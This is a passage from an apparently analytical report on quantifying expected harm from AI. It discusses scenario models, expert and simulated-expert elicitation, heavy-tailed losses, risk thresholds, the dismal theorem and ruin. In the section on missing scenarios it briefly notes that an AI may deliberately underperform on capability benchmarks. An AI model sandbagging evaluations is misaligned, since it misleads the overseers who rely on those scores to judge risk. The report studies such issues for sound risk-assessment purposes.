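An analyst also needs the average severity of failures to turn a failure rate into an expected loss, and none of these tests measures it. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, or ten times as many. But if each of the rare failures caused 100 times the loss, fixing the 100 rare faults would prevent ten times as much expected loss as fixing the frequent one.

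The forecast can also be too low when users change their queries in response to the model's answers, a case Jones and colleagues did not study. Even someone who just repeats a query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful response has a 99% chance of getting one within 50,000 tries. A sample of ordinary conversations would contain few people that persistent.

The forecasts also treat the model as fixed, so they leave out faults that arrive later and affect every user. Suppose a model fails once per million queries on ordinary days, but on one day in 1,000 a bad update raises the rate to once per 1,000 queries. The long-run average is about 2 failures per million queries, and half of them happen on the bad days. A test on an ordinary day would find a rate of 1 per million, however many queries it used. Repeating the test for every update would catch this fault, but only if the developer finished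 testing before release.

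## What scenario models and expert estimates produce

Analysts can use tests to forecast how often a model will fail, but not how much harm an unprecedented disaster would do. To estimate that harm, they describe how it could come about and ask experts for the missing numbers. This produces estimates of expected loss for individual scenarios. The analysts have not combined these estimates into a total, and their methods handle rare, large losses badly.

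### From a scenario to an expected loss

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method of this kind in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, which they developed on cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
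2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, past cases and a specialist's review.
4. For each factor, pick a benchmark that measures a relevant AI ability.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty on that benchmark.
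6. Combine the answers by simulation into an estimate of the yearly loss.

The main factors multiply together:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is $40 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the loss would be about five times as large. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who set every factor 20% too low would estimate only 41% of the true loss.

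An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. In a ransomware scenario, SaferAI's starting estimates were 50% for running code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting files. About 32% of attackers would get through all three. To check its review process, SaferAI falsified three of the scenario's twelve probabilities, for example by cutting the 90% estimate to 25%, and rewrote the reasoning to match. The reviewer knew that some values might be false, and his comments on all three leaned towards the original values. This is modest evidence that a specialist can spot large errors in familiar steps. The check involved only one reviewer and did not include estimates of damage.

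Multiplying averages is correct only if the factors don't rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance of 100 attackers who succeed 10% of the time or 300 who succeed 30% of the time, because easy targets attract more criminals. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 50, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 40. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this link between the number of attackers and their success rate.

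### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's companion study applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part and worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers is 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale. The experts answered once, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and answered again.

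Repeating this for every scenario would have taken months of specialists' time, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. These were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly loss was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. The largest proportional rise was in phishing. Estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

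The two scenarios in which the estimate fell were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The other part has to do with tails. For quantities such as damage, the method converts each expert's answers into a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

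Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of 10, a range of 5 to 135, and a mean of 30. To reflect a little help from AI, a simulated expert might raise the most likely value to 12 but give a range of only 6 to 18, which would lower the mean to 12. The simulated experts often did give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones they started from, so an apparent fall in risk can come from leaving out the worst cases.

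On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Their distribution was so skewed that its mean was higher than three-quarters of the values, and its tail grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. Eight of the nine models use estimates from the simulated experts, who gave the thinner tail, so those models' risk estimates may well be too low.

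The human estimates have their own weakness, since the mean of a small group can depend on one member. If eight experts expect a loss of $100 million and a ninth expects $10 billion, the group's mean is $1.2 billion, while its median is $100 million.

### Where the tail goes missing

The distributions that SaferAI fits to experts' answers all have a maximum. Suppose an expert's answers about average damage per attack lead to a distribution with a minimum of $20,000, a most likely value of $100,000 and a maximum of $1 million. Its mean is about $237,000. If the expert has overlooked a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attack does $1 billion of damage, the true average is about $1.2 million, which the simulation can never produce because it is above the distribution's maximum.

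The experts' ranges also reflect only their uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Suppose a scenario has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and the experts are certain of both numbers. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and the simulation would return exactly that amount every time. Someone who read that as a forecast of actual losses would conclude that a loss above $1 billion was impossible.

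The method Murray and colleagues use gives the probability that *expected* annual damage exceeds some amount, although they present it as giving the probability that annual damage itself does. They list a two-level simulation that would separate uncertainty about expected damage from the random variation in damage from year to year, but have not used it.

This second problem is tolerable for someone who only wants to add up expected losses, because the sum requires only accurate means. An expert's estimate of an average should in principle include the rare disasters, but as Murray and colleagues point out, people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively, and damage per attack is the factor most likely to have a heavy tail. An expert whose sense of the average comes from past attacks will tend to underestimate it, because loss records usually contain too few of the largest losses.

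SaferAI's researchers think their method probably understates total risk when tails are fat, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. In the first example, that could mean keeping the $40 million for ordinary attacks and adding a separate entry for a catastrophic one. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss would add $100 million in expected losses, more than all the ordinary attacks combined. The separate entry makes the assumption about a catastrophic attack visible, but someone still has to supply the probability.

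Some of their other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI's dangerous abilities, and they leave out any improvement in defences. A developer with effective safeguards, or a bank that used AI to find its own weaknesses first, would face a smaller loss than the models imply. It isn't obvious whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

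### Scenarios missing from the sum

Neither SaferAI paper gives a figure for total risk. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in their example lists, and the cyber study models nine scenarios. The results for those nine can't be scaled up to 560 because they are not a random sample. The researchers chose them partly because such attacks were already common and partly because they expected AI to help with them. They think this preference for familiar attacks is defensible over the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk. That is plausible for the number of attacks but less convincing for expected loss, which one unfamiliar attack could dominate.

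Individual scenarios can also have gaps. If an attacker has two independent routes into a network and each works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%. A third independent route that nobody listed, also at 20%, raises the chance to 49%. Engineers often add a "leak" term to cover unlisted routes. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity.

The same error could make every estimate too low. All the scenario models take AI ability from benchmark scores, and a score may be too low because the testers didn't draw out the AI's full ability or because the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh any other parameter if they included it. Modelling more scenarios would not average out the error, just as assessing more reactors did not correct for the floods and earthquakes that every assessment left out.

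*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to leave fewer catastrophes out of an estimate. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who works from records alone counts only the first group. The underlying mistake is to believe that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

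Their model is a US government programme on terrorism insurance. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, in one case a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, again and again:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
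3. The organisers combine this with estimates for events that have already happened, using a compound loss process like the ones insurers use.
4. They publish the result, and the first team writes another story.

Suppose records show a $5 billion AI-related outage about once a decade, or $500 million a year. A team then imagines a failure that underwriters price at a 1-in-500 yearly chance of $200 billion, which adds $400 million. The combined estimate is $900 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who never speculates formally but still picks up some fraction π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate falls short by

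(1 − π) × λ × ξ,

where λ is the yearly rate of the imagined event and ξ its average loss. With π at one quarter, the shortfall is $300 million.

The formula compares two estimates but doesn't show that the larger one is closer to the truth, because nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues at first assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. They then note that if everyone is too frightened, the exercise can raise a false alarm, especially in the early rounds. Their main protection against this is keeping the writers and the underwriters separate. An underwriter who didn't write the story has less reason to believe it and can give a gripping but far-fetched plot a probability close to zero.

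The details that make a scenario easy to price also make it improbable. The Atlanta exercise specifies a street corner, a date and an hour, and the chance of exactly that attack is practically nil. To be useful in adding up expected harm, a scenario has to represent a class of events, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities, and underwriters have to price the whole class. Carpenter and colleagues state that the classes must also not overlap, but two teams writing detailed scenarios about AI could easily describe the same disaster from different starting points.

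The mathematics is also poorly suited to heavy-tailed losses. The proofs use a moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(sX) over the possible losses X. For a heavy-tailed loss, that average is infinite for every positive s. The paper says its framework can handle extreme losses, and the formula for the shortfall needs only a finite mean. But if α is 1 or less and losses are uncapped, the mean is infinite and that formula fails too.

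The estimate omits the third group of catastrophes no matter how many rounds the teams complete. The running total can't be used to judge how much harm is still uncounted, because even if ten scenarios in a row each add less than the one before, the eleventh could add more than those ten combined.

### A survey of 24 risks

Asking experts about broad categories avoids having to list every scenario. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey led by researchers at MIT, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing their probabilities among five levels of severity for the period to 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no new measures specific to AI, they gave the top level, "catastrophic", an average probability above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

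"Dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate among the five most severe risks, at 21.5%. It fell to 12% with the survey's "pragmatic mitigations". Five risks stayed above 10% with these mitigations, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These estimates are conditional, so a forecast would also need the probability that the mitigations happen. If that probability were one half, the estimate for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%.

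The catastrophic level starts at $100 billion of damage or 1 million deaths and has no upper limit, so the expected loss is undetermined. The table combines the 21.5% figure with different assumptions about losses above the threshold. For simplicity, it assumes that every expert considered only monetary damage.

| Losses above $100 billion | Average catastrophe | Contribution to expected loss by 2030 |
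|---|---|---|
| All exactly at the threshold | $100 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $300 billion | $65 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $1.1 trillion | $237 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1, no cap | infinite | infinite |

The experts' answers are the same in every row. The lower levels matter little by comparison, because the level just below catastrophe stops at $10 billion. Even if every other outcome were that bad, together they would add less than $8 billion to the expected loss. (As the paper describes the scale, a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level.) Almost all of the expected loss therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, which the experts were not asked to estimate.

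Some experts were considering harms other than financial loss. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. One expert could take "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths and another the collapse of democratic institutions, and the researchers concede that such thresholds may not be equivalent.

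The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which had an estimated 21.0% chance of catastrophe. Adding the chances for the two categories gives 42.5%, but if experts were picturing the same events under both, the chance of either is 21.5%. "Competitive dynamics" covers the pressure on developers to release unsafe systems, and much of its harm would therefore come through other categories.

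Eighteen risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%. That could be an expected number of catastrophes, at least 1.8 by 2030, if each catastrophe were counted under only one risk, but it can't be a probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The survey supports neither figure. It did not cover joint probabilities, and it warns that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation alone would not distort a sum of expected losses, but counting the same catastrophe under several risks does, and nobody can correct for that without knowing which events the experts had in mind.

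The probabilities are also imprecise. The authors describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They consider the results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That may be good enough for ranking risks, but in a sum, a factor of ten turns $21.5 billion into about $2 billion or $215 billion, even before the choice of tail distribution adds its own uncertainty.

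### What AI developers publish

AI developers know more than anyone else about their own models and how much people use them, so they are the obvious source for an estimate of total expected harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found in December 2025 that published risk estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely limited to measuring what models can do. The companies' safety frameworks also focus on capabilities, according to Murray and colleagues, setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and attaching safeguards to each.

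A capability score is an input to a risk calculation, but it gives neither the probability of harm nor its size, so scores can't be added up to get expected harm. A verbal risk rating is too imprecise to supply those numbers. If a developer calls the risk of a $100 billion loss "low", it might mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100,000, which would make the expected annual loss $100 million or $1 million.

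The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. Multiplying such a rate by total flight hours gives the expected number of failures. For 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each, a failure at exactly that rate would happen about once in 33 years. An AI developer could publish a similar rate per billion conversations, and it already knows how many conversations it handles. To calculate an expected loss, it would still need the average loss per failure, including failures it has never seen.

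## Objections from risk analysis and climate economics

Even a developer that knew its failure rate and its average loss per failure could be wrong to base decisions on the two multiplied together. Some risk analysts object that an average hides the disasters. The economist Martin Weitzman found conditions under which the expected loss of welfare is infinite, even though there is a limit to how much anyone can lose. Others argue that averages are misleading when a single loss can leave no chance to recover, or that the chance of an error in a calculation is often greater than the tiny probability it produces.

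### Risk as a curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? They define risk as the whole table of scenarios, where each line gives a scenario's description, probability and amount of damage. Adding up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario down gives a curve that shows the chance of reaching each level of damage.

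Some risk analysts reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the full distribution of outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick consider even a single curve insufficient, because the analyst is also unsure how often each scenario would occur. They draw a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. For an AI system, the 50% curve might put the frequency of a $1 billion loss at once in 1,000 years, and the 90% curve might put it at once in 50 years. An expected loss combines the curves into one number, so a manager could not tell whether it came from a well-measured frequency or a guess.

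The reply is that curves are harder to combine than averages. In the earlier example of 10,000 deployments, separate assessments were enough to calculate the expected total, but the curve for the total also depended on whether the deployments shared a fault.

Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a risk curve to one number by assigning a utility to each level of damage and averaging the utilities. They warn that this loses a lot of information, and suggest that a decision-maker might do better to compare the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra cost. Comparing curves this way is much less practical for a thousand AI deployments than for two reactor designs.

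*Beyond Expected Value* (Males, 2002) gives the US Army Corps of Engineers similar advice. One of its examples compares two plans. The first has average net benefits of $5 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and the second averages $4 million with a standard deviation of $2 million. If the benefits are normally distributed, the first plan has an 11% chance of a net loss and the second has a 2% chance.

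Averages matter more to an organisation with many independent projects. A hundred projects like the first would beat a hundred like the second about 99% of the time. But if all the projects of each type rose and fell together, the figure would drop to 59%. The case for relying on the average is therefore weakest when deployments share faults.

### Averaging the worst cases separately

Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argues that averaging catastrophes with minor events understates the catastrophes. He thinks managers care much more about the case in front of them than about the average result over many similar cases.

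His remedy is to calculate several averages. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) describes the usual version, which divides outcomes into three ranges (likely and mild, intermediate, and unlikely and severe) and averages each separately. The average for the most severe range is an expected shortfall.

*Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation* (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson, 1996) shows both why someone might want this method and what is wrong with it. It considers raising a hypothetical dam and widening its spillway. These changes make failure ten times less likely, but the taller dam releases more water if it fails.

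| | Existing dam | Modified dam |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage if it fails | $70 million | $100 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $480,800 | $484,100 |
| Average damage in the worst 1 in 10,000 years | $70 million | $23 million |
| Average damage in the worst 1 in 100,000 years | $70 million | $100 million |

The expected damage rises only slightly, because most of it comes from ordinary floods. Haimes's method shows the difference, but the result depends on where the analyst puts the boundary. The modified dam looks much better if the boundary is set at the worst 1 in 10,000 years, but worse if it is set at the worst 1 in 100,000.

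Stedinger and colleagues prefer to report the expected damage from all events above a chosen size. For events above $20 million, this is $7,000 a year for the existing dam and about $1,000 for the modified one. These amounts show the improvement, and an analyst can still add them across dams because each is part of an expected value.

A simulation based on a real dam in the northeastern United States gave a similar result. Raising the dam by 10 feet cut the yearly chance of failure from 23 in a million to 1.6 in a million, but expected damage stayed at $25.1 million a year and expected deaths at 1.47. Stedinger and colleagues then tried a heavier-tailed distribution of rainfall. The existing dam became nine times more likely to fail, yet expected deaths fell slightly, to 1.43, because the new distribution produced fewer of the moderate floods that kill one or two people.

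Haimes's objection applies best to cases like these, where disasters make up a small part of the average. Failure accounts for only about 1.5% of the hypothetical dam's expected damage. Disasters can make up far more of the average when losses are heavy-tailed. In the earlier Pareto example with α = 1.1, half the expected loss came from incidents more than 1,000 times the minimum size. An expected total for AI could therefore come mostly from disasters, and a manager who saw only the total would not know that it was a poor guide to losses in an ordinary year.

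### Curves of frequency against deaths

Safety regulators often use a version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve called an F/N curve. For each number N, it shows the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a well-known example from a 1975 reactor safety study, which put air crashes and dam failures on the same chart. Regulators of dams and chemical plants draw a limit on such a chart and check whether a site's curve stays below it.

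The area under an F/N curve is the expected number of deaths a year. If a site has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills exactly three people, F is 0.01 for N = 1, 2 and 3, and the three values add up to 0.03 expected deaths a year.

F/N curves can also be added, because expected numbers of accidents add up just as expected losses do. If each of 100 plants has a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, the expected number of such accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year. But adding the curves gives the wrong result when one fault kills people at many sites. If a faulty medical AI killed one patient at each of 1,000 hospitals, the sum of the hospitals' curves would show 1,000 accidents with one death each, when it should show one accident with 1,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, so in this case it is more robust than the curve.

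The slope of the regulator's limit shows how averse the regulator is to large accidents. A neutral limit requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants requires them to be a hundred times rarer, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more.

A site whose curve ran exactly along a neutral limit would have a tail index of 1. Accidents killing 10 to 100 people would contribute as many expected deaths as those killing 100 to 1,000, and the same would hold for each larger tenfold range, up to the largest possible accident. Staying below a neutral limit at every point therefore caps the expected number of deaths only if something else limits the size of accidents. With the Dutch slope, each tenfold range contributes a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before.

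### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers similar limits for the most capable AI systems. A threshold might limit how much a new model may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. It can be a single expected value or a series of points like those on an F/N chart, which regulators use more often for deaths.

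Risk thresholds would let a developer treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, by measuring both in deaths or dollars. Setting the thresholds in advance would also make it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

The main argument against relying on estimates of AI risk is that they are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues also warn that developers would have an incentive to produce low estimates, much as banks did when their own models determined how much capital they had to hold. They suggest splitting a scenario into stages and asking different assessors about each, so that no assessor could easily steer the final figure.

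"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that developers define acceptable levels of risk and use them to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Developers would then base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk, and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several until the estimates improve.

Existing industries disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If 1,000 sites each just met the standard, such an accident would happen on average about once every 1,000 years under the loosest standard and once every 100 million years under the strictest.

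The number of things a threshold covers matters just as much. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed almost unchanged. For AI, a limit on the total would account for the number of models, but someone would have to divide it among developers.

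Developers could also disagree about the baseline for measuring added risk. Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring how much a model adds to a risk that already exists, such as cyberattacks. But if every developer counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, each may find that its own model adds little, and all may release dangerous systems.

### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

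A regulator can give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would justify. If an accident with N deaths counts as N² units of harm, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 separate accidents that kill one person each. The regulator should then accept up to 10,000 separate deaths to prevent 100 people from dying together. Few people would defend that trade, though a smaller extra weight gives less extreme results.

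The decision analyst Ralph Keeney described another difficulty in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one policy is certain to kill one particular person out of two, and another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies. The second is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both people, so a regulator averse to catastrophe should choose the first.

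The same conflict arises in larger groups. If the risks are independent, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone in the group, where p is each person's probability of dying. For a fixed expected number of deaths, this sum is largest when everyone faces the same p. Sharing risk equally therefore makes an unusually high death toll more likely.

Keeney's result assumes that the risks to different people are independent. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two people dies would give each a 50% chance of dying, but they could not both die. Regulators can rarely link risks so that one person's death prevents another's.

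If a large accident does extra damage, such as by overwhelming hospitals, an analyst can include that damage in the expected loss. A regulator would need a further argument to count the deaths themselves as worse because they happened together.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) questions whether the expectation exists. The same question arises for losses with an infinite mean, but capping those losses makes their expected value finite. In Weitzman's model, the expectation can be infinite even though people can never lose more than everything they have.

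Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and uses C for consumption in about two centuries, net of all climate damage. He then asks how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. That depends on the average of C^−η, the marginal utility of consumption, or how much an extra unit matters to someone who already has C. With η = 2, which he considers plausible, an extra unit matters four times as much to someone who has half as much.

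The argument has four steps.

1. Let y = ln C be the growth in consumption. If y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, average marginal utility is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. In practice, nobody knows s. An analyst has to estimate it from n observations, together with prior knowledge of strength k, and then average over all the values it might have. Averaging over narrow and wide bell curves gives a distribution with heavier tails, called Student's t. For very low y, its density falls like a power law with exponent n + k.
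3. As y falls, marginal utility rises exponentially, as e^(−ηy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power law, so average marginal utility is infinite however large n is.
4. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest survivable level of consumption, D. He derives it from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). His "dismal theorem" is that average marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

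The third step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose n + k = 10 and η = 2, and compare a future in which consumption falls to 1% of today's level with one in which it falls to 0.01%. In the second future, the fall in y is twice as large, so the density is about 1,000 times lower. But marginal utility is 10,000 times higher, so the worse future contributes more to the average. Doubling the fall in y again takes consumption to a hundred-millionth of today's level, which lowers the density by another factor of about 1,000 and raises marginal utility by another factor of 100 million.

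Weitzman thought such tails mattered for real policy. He estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, based on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus an allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that a tail this poorly known can affect a cost-benefit analysis more than the choice of discount rate does.

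### Which assumptions produce the infinity

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The distribution must have a sufficiently heavy tail of very low consumption, and marginal utility must rise without bound as consumption approaches zero. If an extra unit of consumption can be worth at most a million times what it is worth today, its expected value can't exceed that limit, however heavy the tail is.

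The infinity can also come from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive on. With n + k = 100, the exponential overtakes the power law only when consumption falls below about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's level, which is far less than a cent a year for the whole world. A model that includes such levels no longer describes an economy.

The economist Antony Millner reviewed the criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). Some critics had denied that the tail was heavy or that the theorem was relevant to cost-benefit analysis. Millner thought these objections held for Weitzman's original model but could be met by an extended one. He found the objection to the utility function more robust. On that objection, economists must decide for themselves how bad a catastrophe would be, because a utility function designed for ordinary changes in income can't measure it.

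Weitzman had anticipated the suggestion that economists cut off the tail. Doing so replaces infinity with a finite number that depends on where they cut. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to the survivable minimum. With λ = 100, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and this outcome adds about 10 to average marginal utility. With λ = 1,000, the minimum is about 0.1%, and the outcome adds about 1,000. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular model.

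The critics are right that the infinity comes from the utility function, but as Weitzman argues, removing the infinity doesn't settle the answer. One clear solution he accepts is having good reason to believe that total damage is limited. Someone assessing a customer-service agent usually has such a reason, because the company can restrict what the agent does, but someone adding up harm from all AI may not have one.

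### Ruin

Suppose an investor repeatedly bets everything on a gamble with a 99% chance of a 50% gain and a 1% chance of losing the entire stake. The expected growth is 0.99 × 1.5 − 1, or 48.5% a round. After 100 rounds, an initial $1 has an expected value of about $149 quadrillion. But the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the investor will most likely have nothing. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of still having any money is about 1 in 23,000.

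If any one AI deployment could bankrupt a company, approving each deployment because its expected profit is positive would be similar to staking everything on each round of a repeated bet. The expected value of such a bet is correct, but it comes entirely from the cases in which the gambler wins every round.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues build on this in their 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. If people keep repeating an activity that carries a fixed chance of ruin each time, ruin eventually becomes almost certain, so no benefit gained before then can justify it. They would therefore forbid any activity that might cause global, irreversible harm unless its proponents can show that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, including harm from small-scale nuclear power.

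Economists reply that the gamble shows only that expected money is a poor guide, and that expected utility can take ruin into account. With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the investor would never bet it all. The best stake is 97% of wealth in each round. Holding back 3% raises the median result after 100 rounds from nothing to about $3 quadrillion.

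Infinite aversion to ruin is too strong as a general rule, however. It would forbid crossing a road to save a minute, because crossing carries some chance of death. Regulators put a finite price on small risks of death. At $10 million per life, which is within the range US agencies use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone counts as a $10 loss. The same price values the deaths of all 8 billion people at $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone counts as an $80 million loss. Expected utility with a finite price still counts a probability that small, although some theories would disregard it.

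The claim that ruin is eventually certain also requires the risk to persist. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Banning an activity may also carry its own risk of ruin. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about nuclear reactors, arguing that every alternative to building them needs a risk analysis too.

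Taleb and colleagues' argument is strongest when people expect to repeat a risk indefinitely and can't learn from a failure. It gives no reason to stop adding up expected losses for harms that a company or society could recover from.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examine this assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the question of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. They split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

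P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

The earlier system had a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, so its expected yearly loss was $100. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and that the yearly chance of disaster would then be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error alone contributes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure, and raises the expected loss to about $100,000. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this.

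Ordinary risks are much less sensitive to errors in the analysis. If the refund agent's 2% chance of a mistake came from an analysis with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of error, and the true figure were 50% when the analysis was wrong, the overall chance would rise only to 2.05%. When the reported probability is tiny, underestimates also matter more than overestimates, because the true value can be far higher but not much lower.

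Serious errors happen even in careful work. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons, more than twice what they expected. Another common error is leaving something out. Garrick, looking back on decades of quantitative risk analysis, names incompleteness as the criticism that stands out most.

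A flawed argument doesn't make a disaster likely, though. A bridge is usually safe even if someone's proof of its safety is wrong. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed has to come from other evidence, and in the example it was an assumption. If it were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw wouldn't change the overall estimate.

Kaplan and Garrick propose adding an "other" category to the table of scenarios for everything the analyst hasn't thought of. The evidence about this category is that no such event has happened yet. If the analyst begins by treating all rates as equally likely, T years without an event imply an expected rate of 1/T a year. After five years without such an event from a new kind of AI agent, the expected rate would be one every five years, a figure that mostly reflects the starting assumption. The absence of events also gives no information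 about how much damage one would do.

Doubt about the model is therefore an estimation problem, and an expected value can include it. Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, that would bring the extra risk back down to one in a billion. Two tests of the same model by the same method would not be independent. A test and a spending limit on the payment server would come closer to independence, because the limit would still hold if the test missed something.

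## Whether tiny probabilities of vast harm should count in full

Under expected loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths is as bad as one certain death. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right. The alternatives they propose can change how we judge a group of deployments, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and losses for each deployment.

### The St Petersburg game

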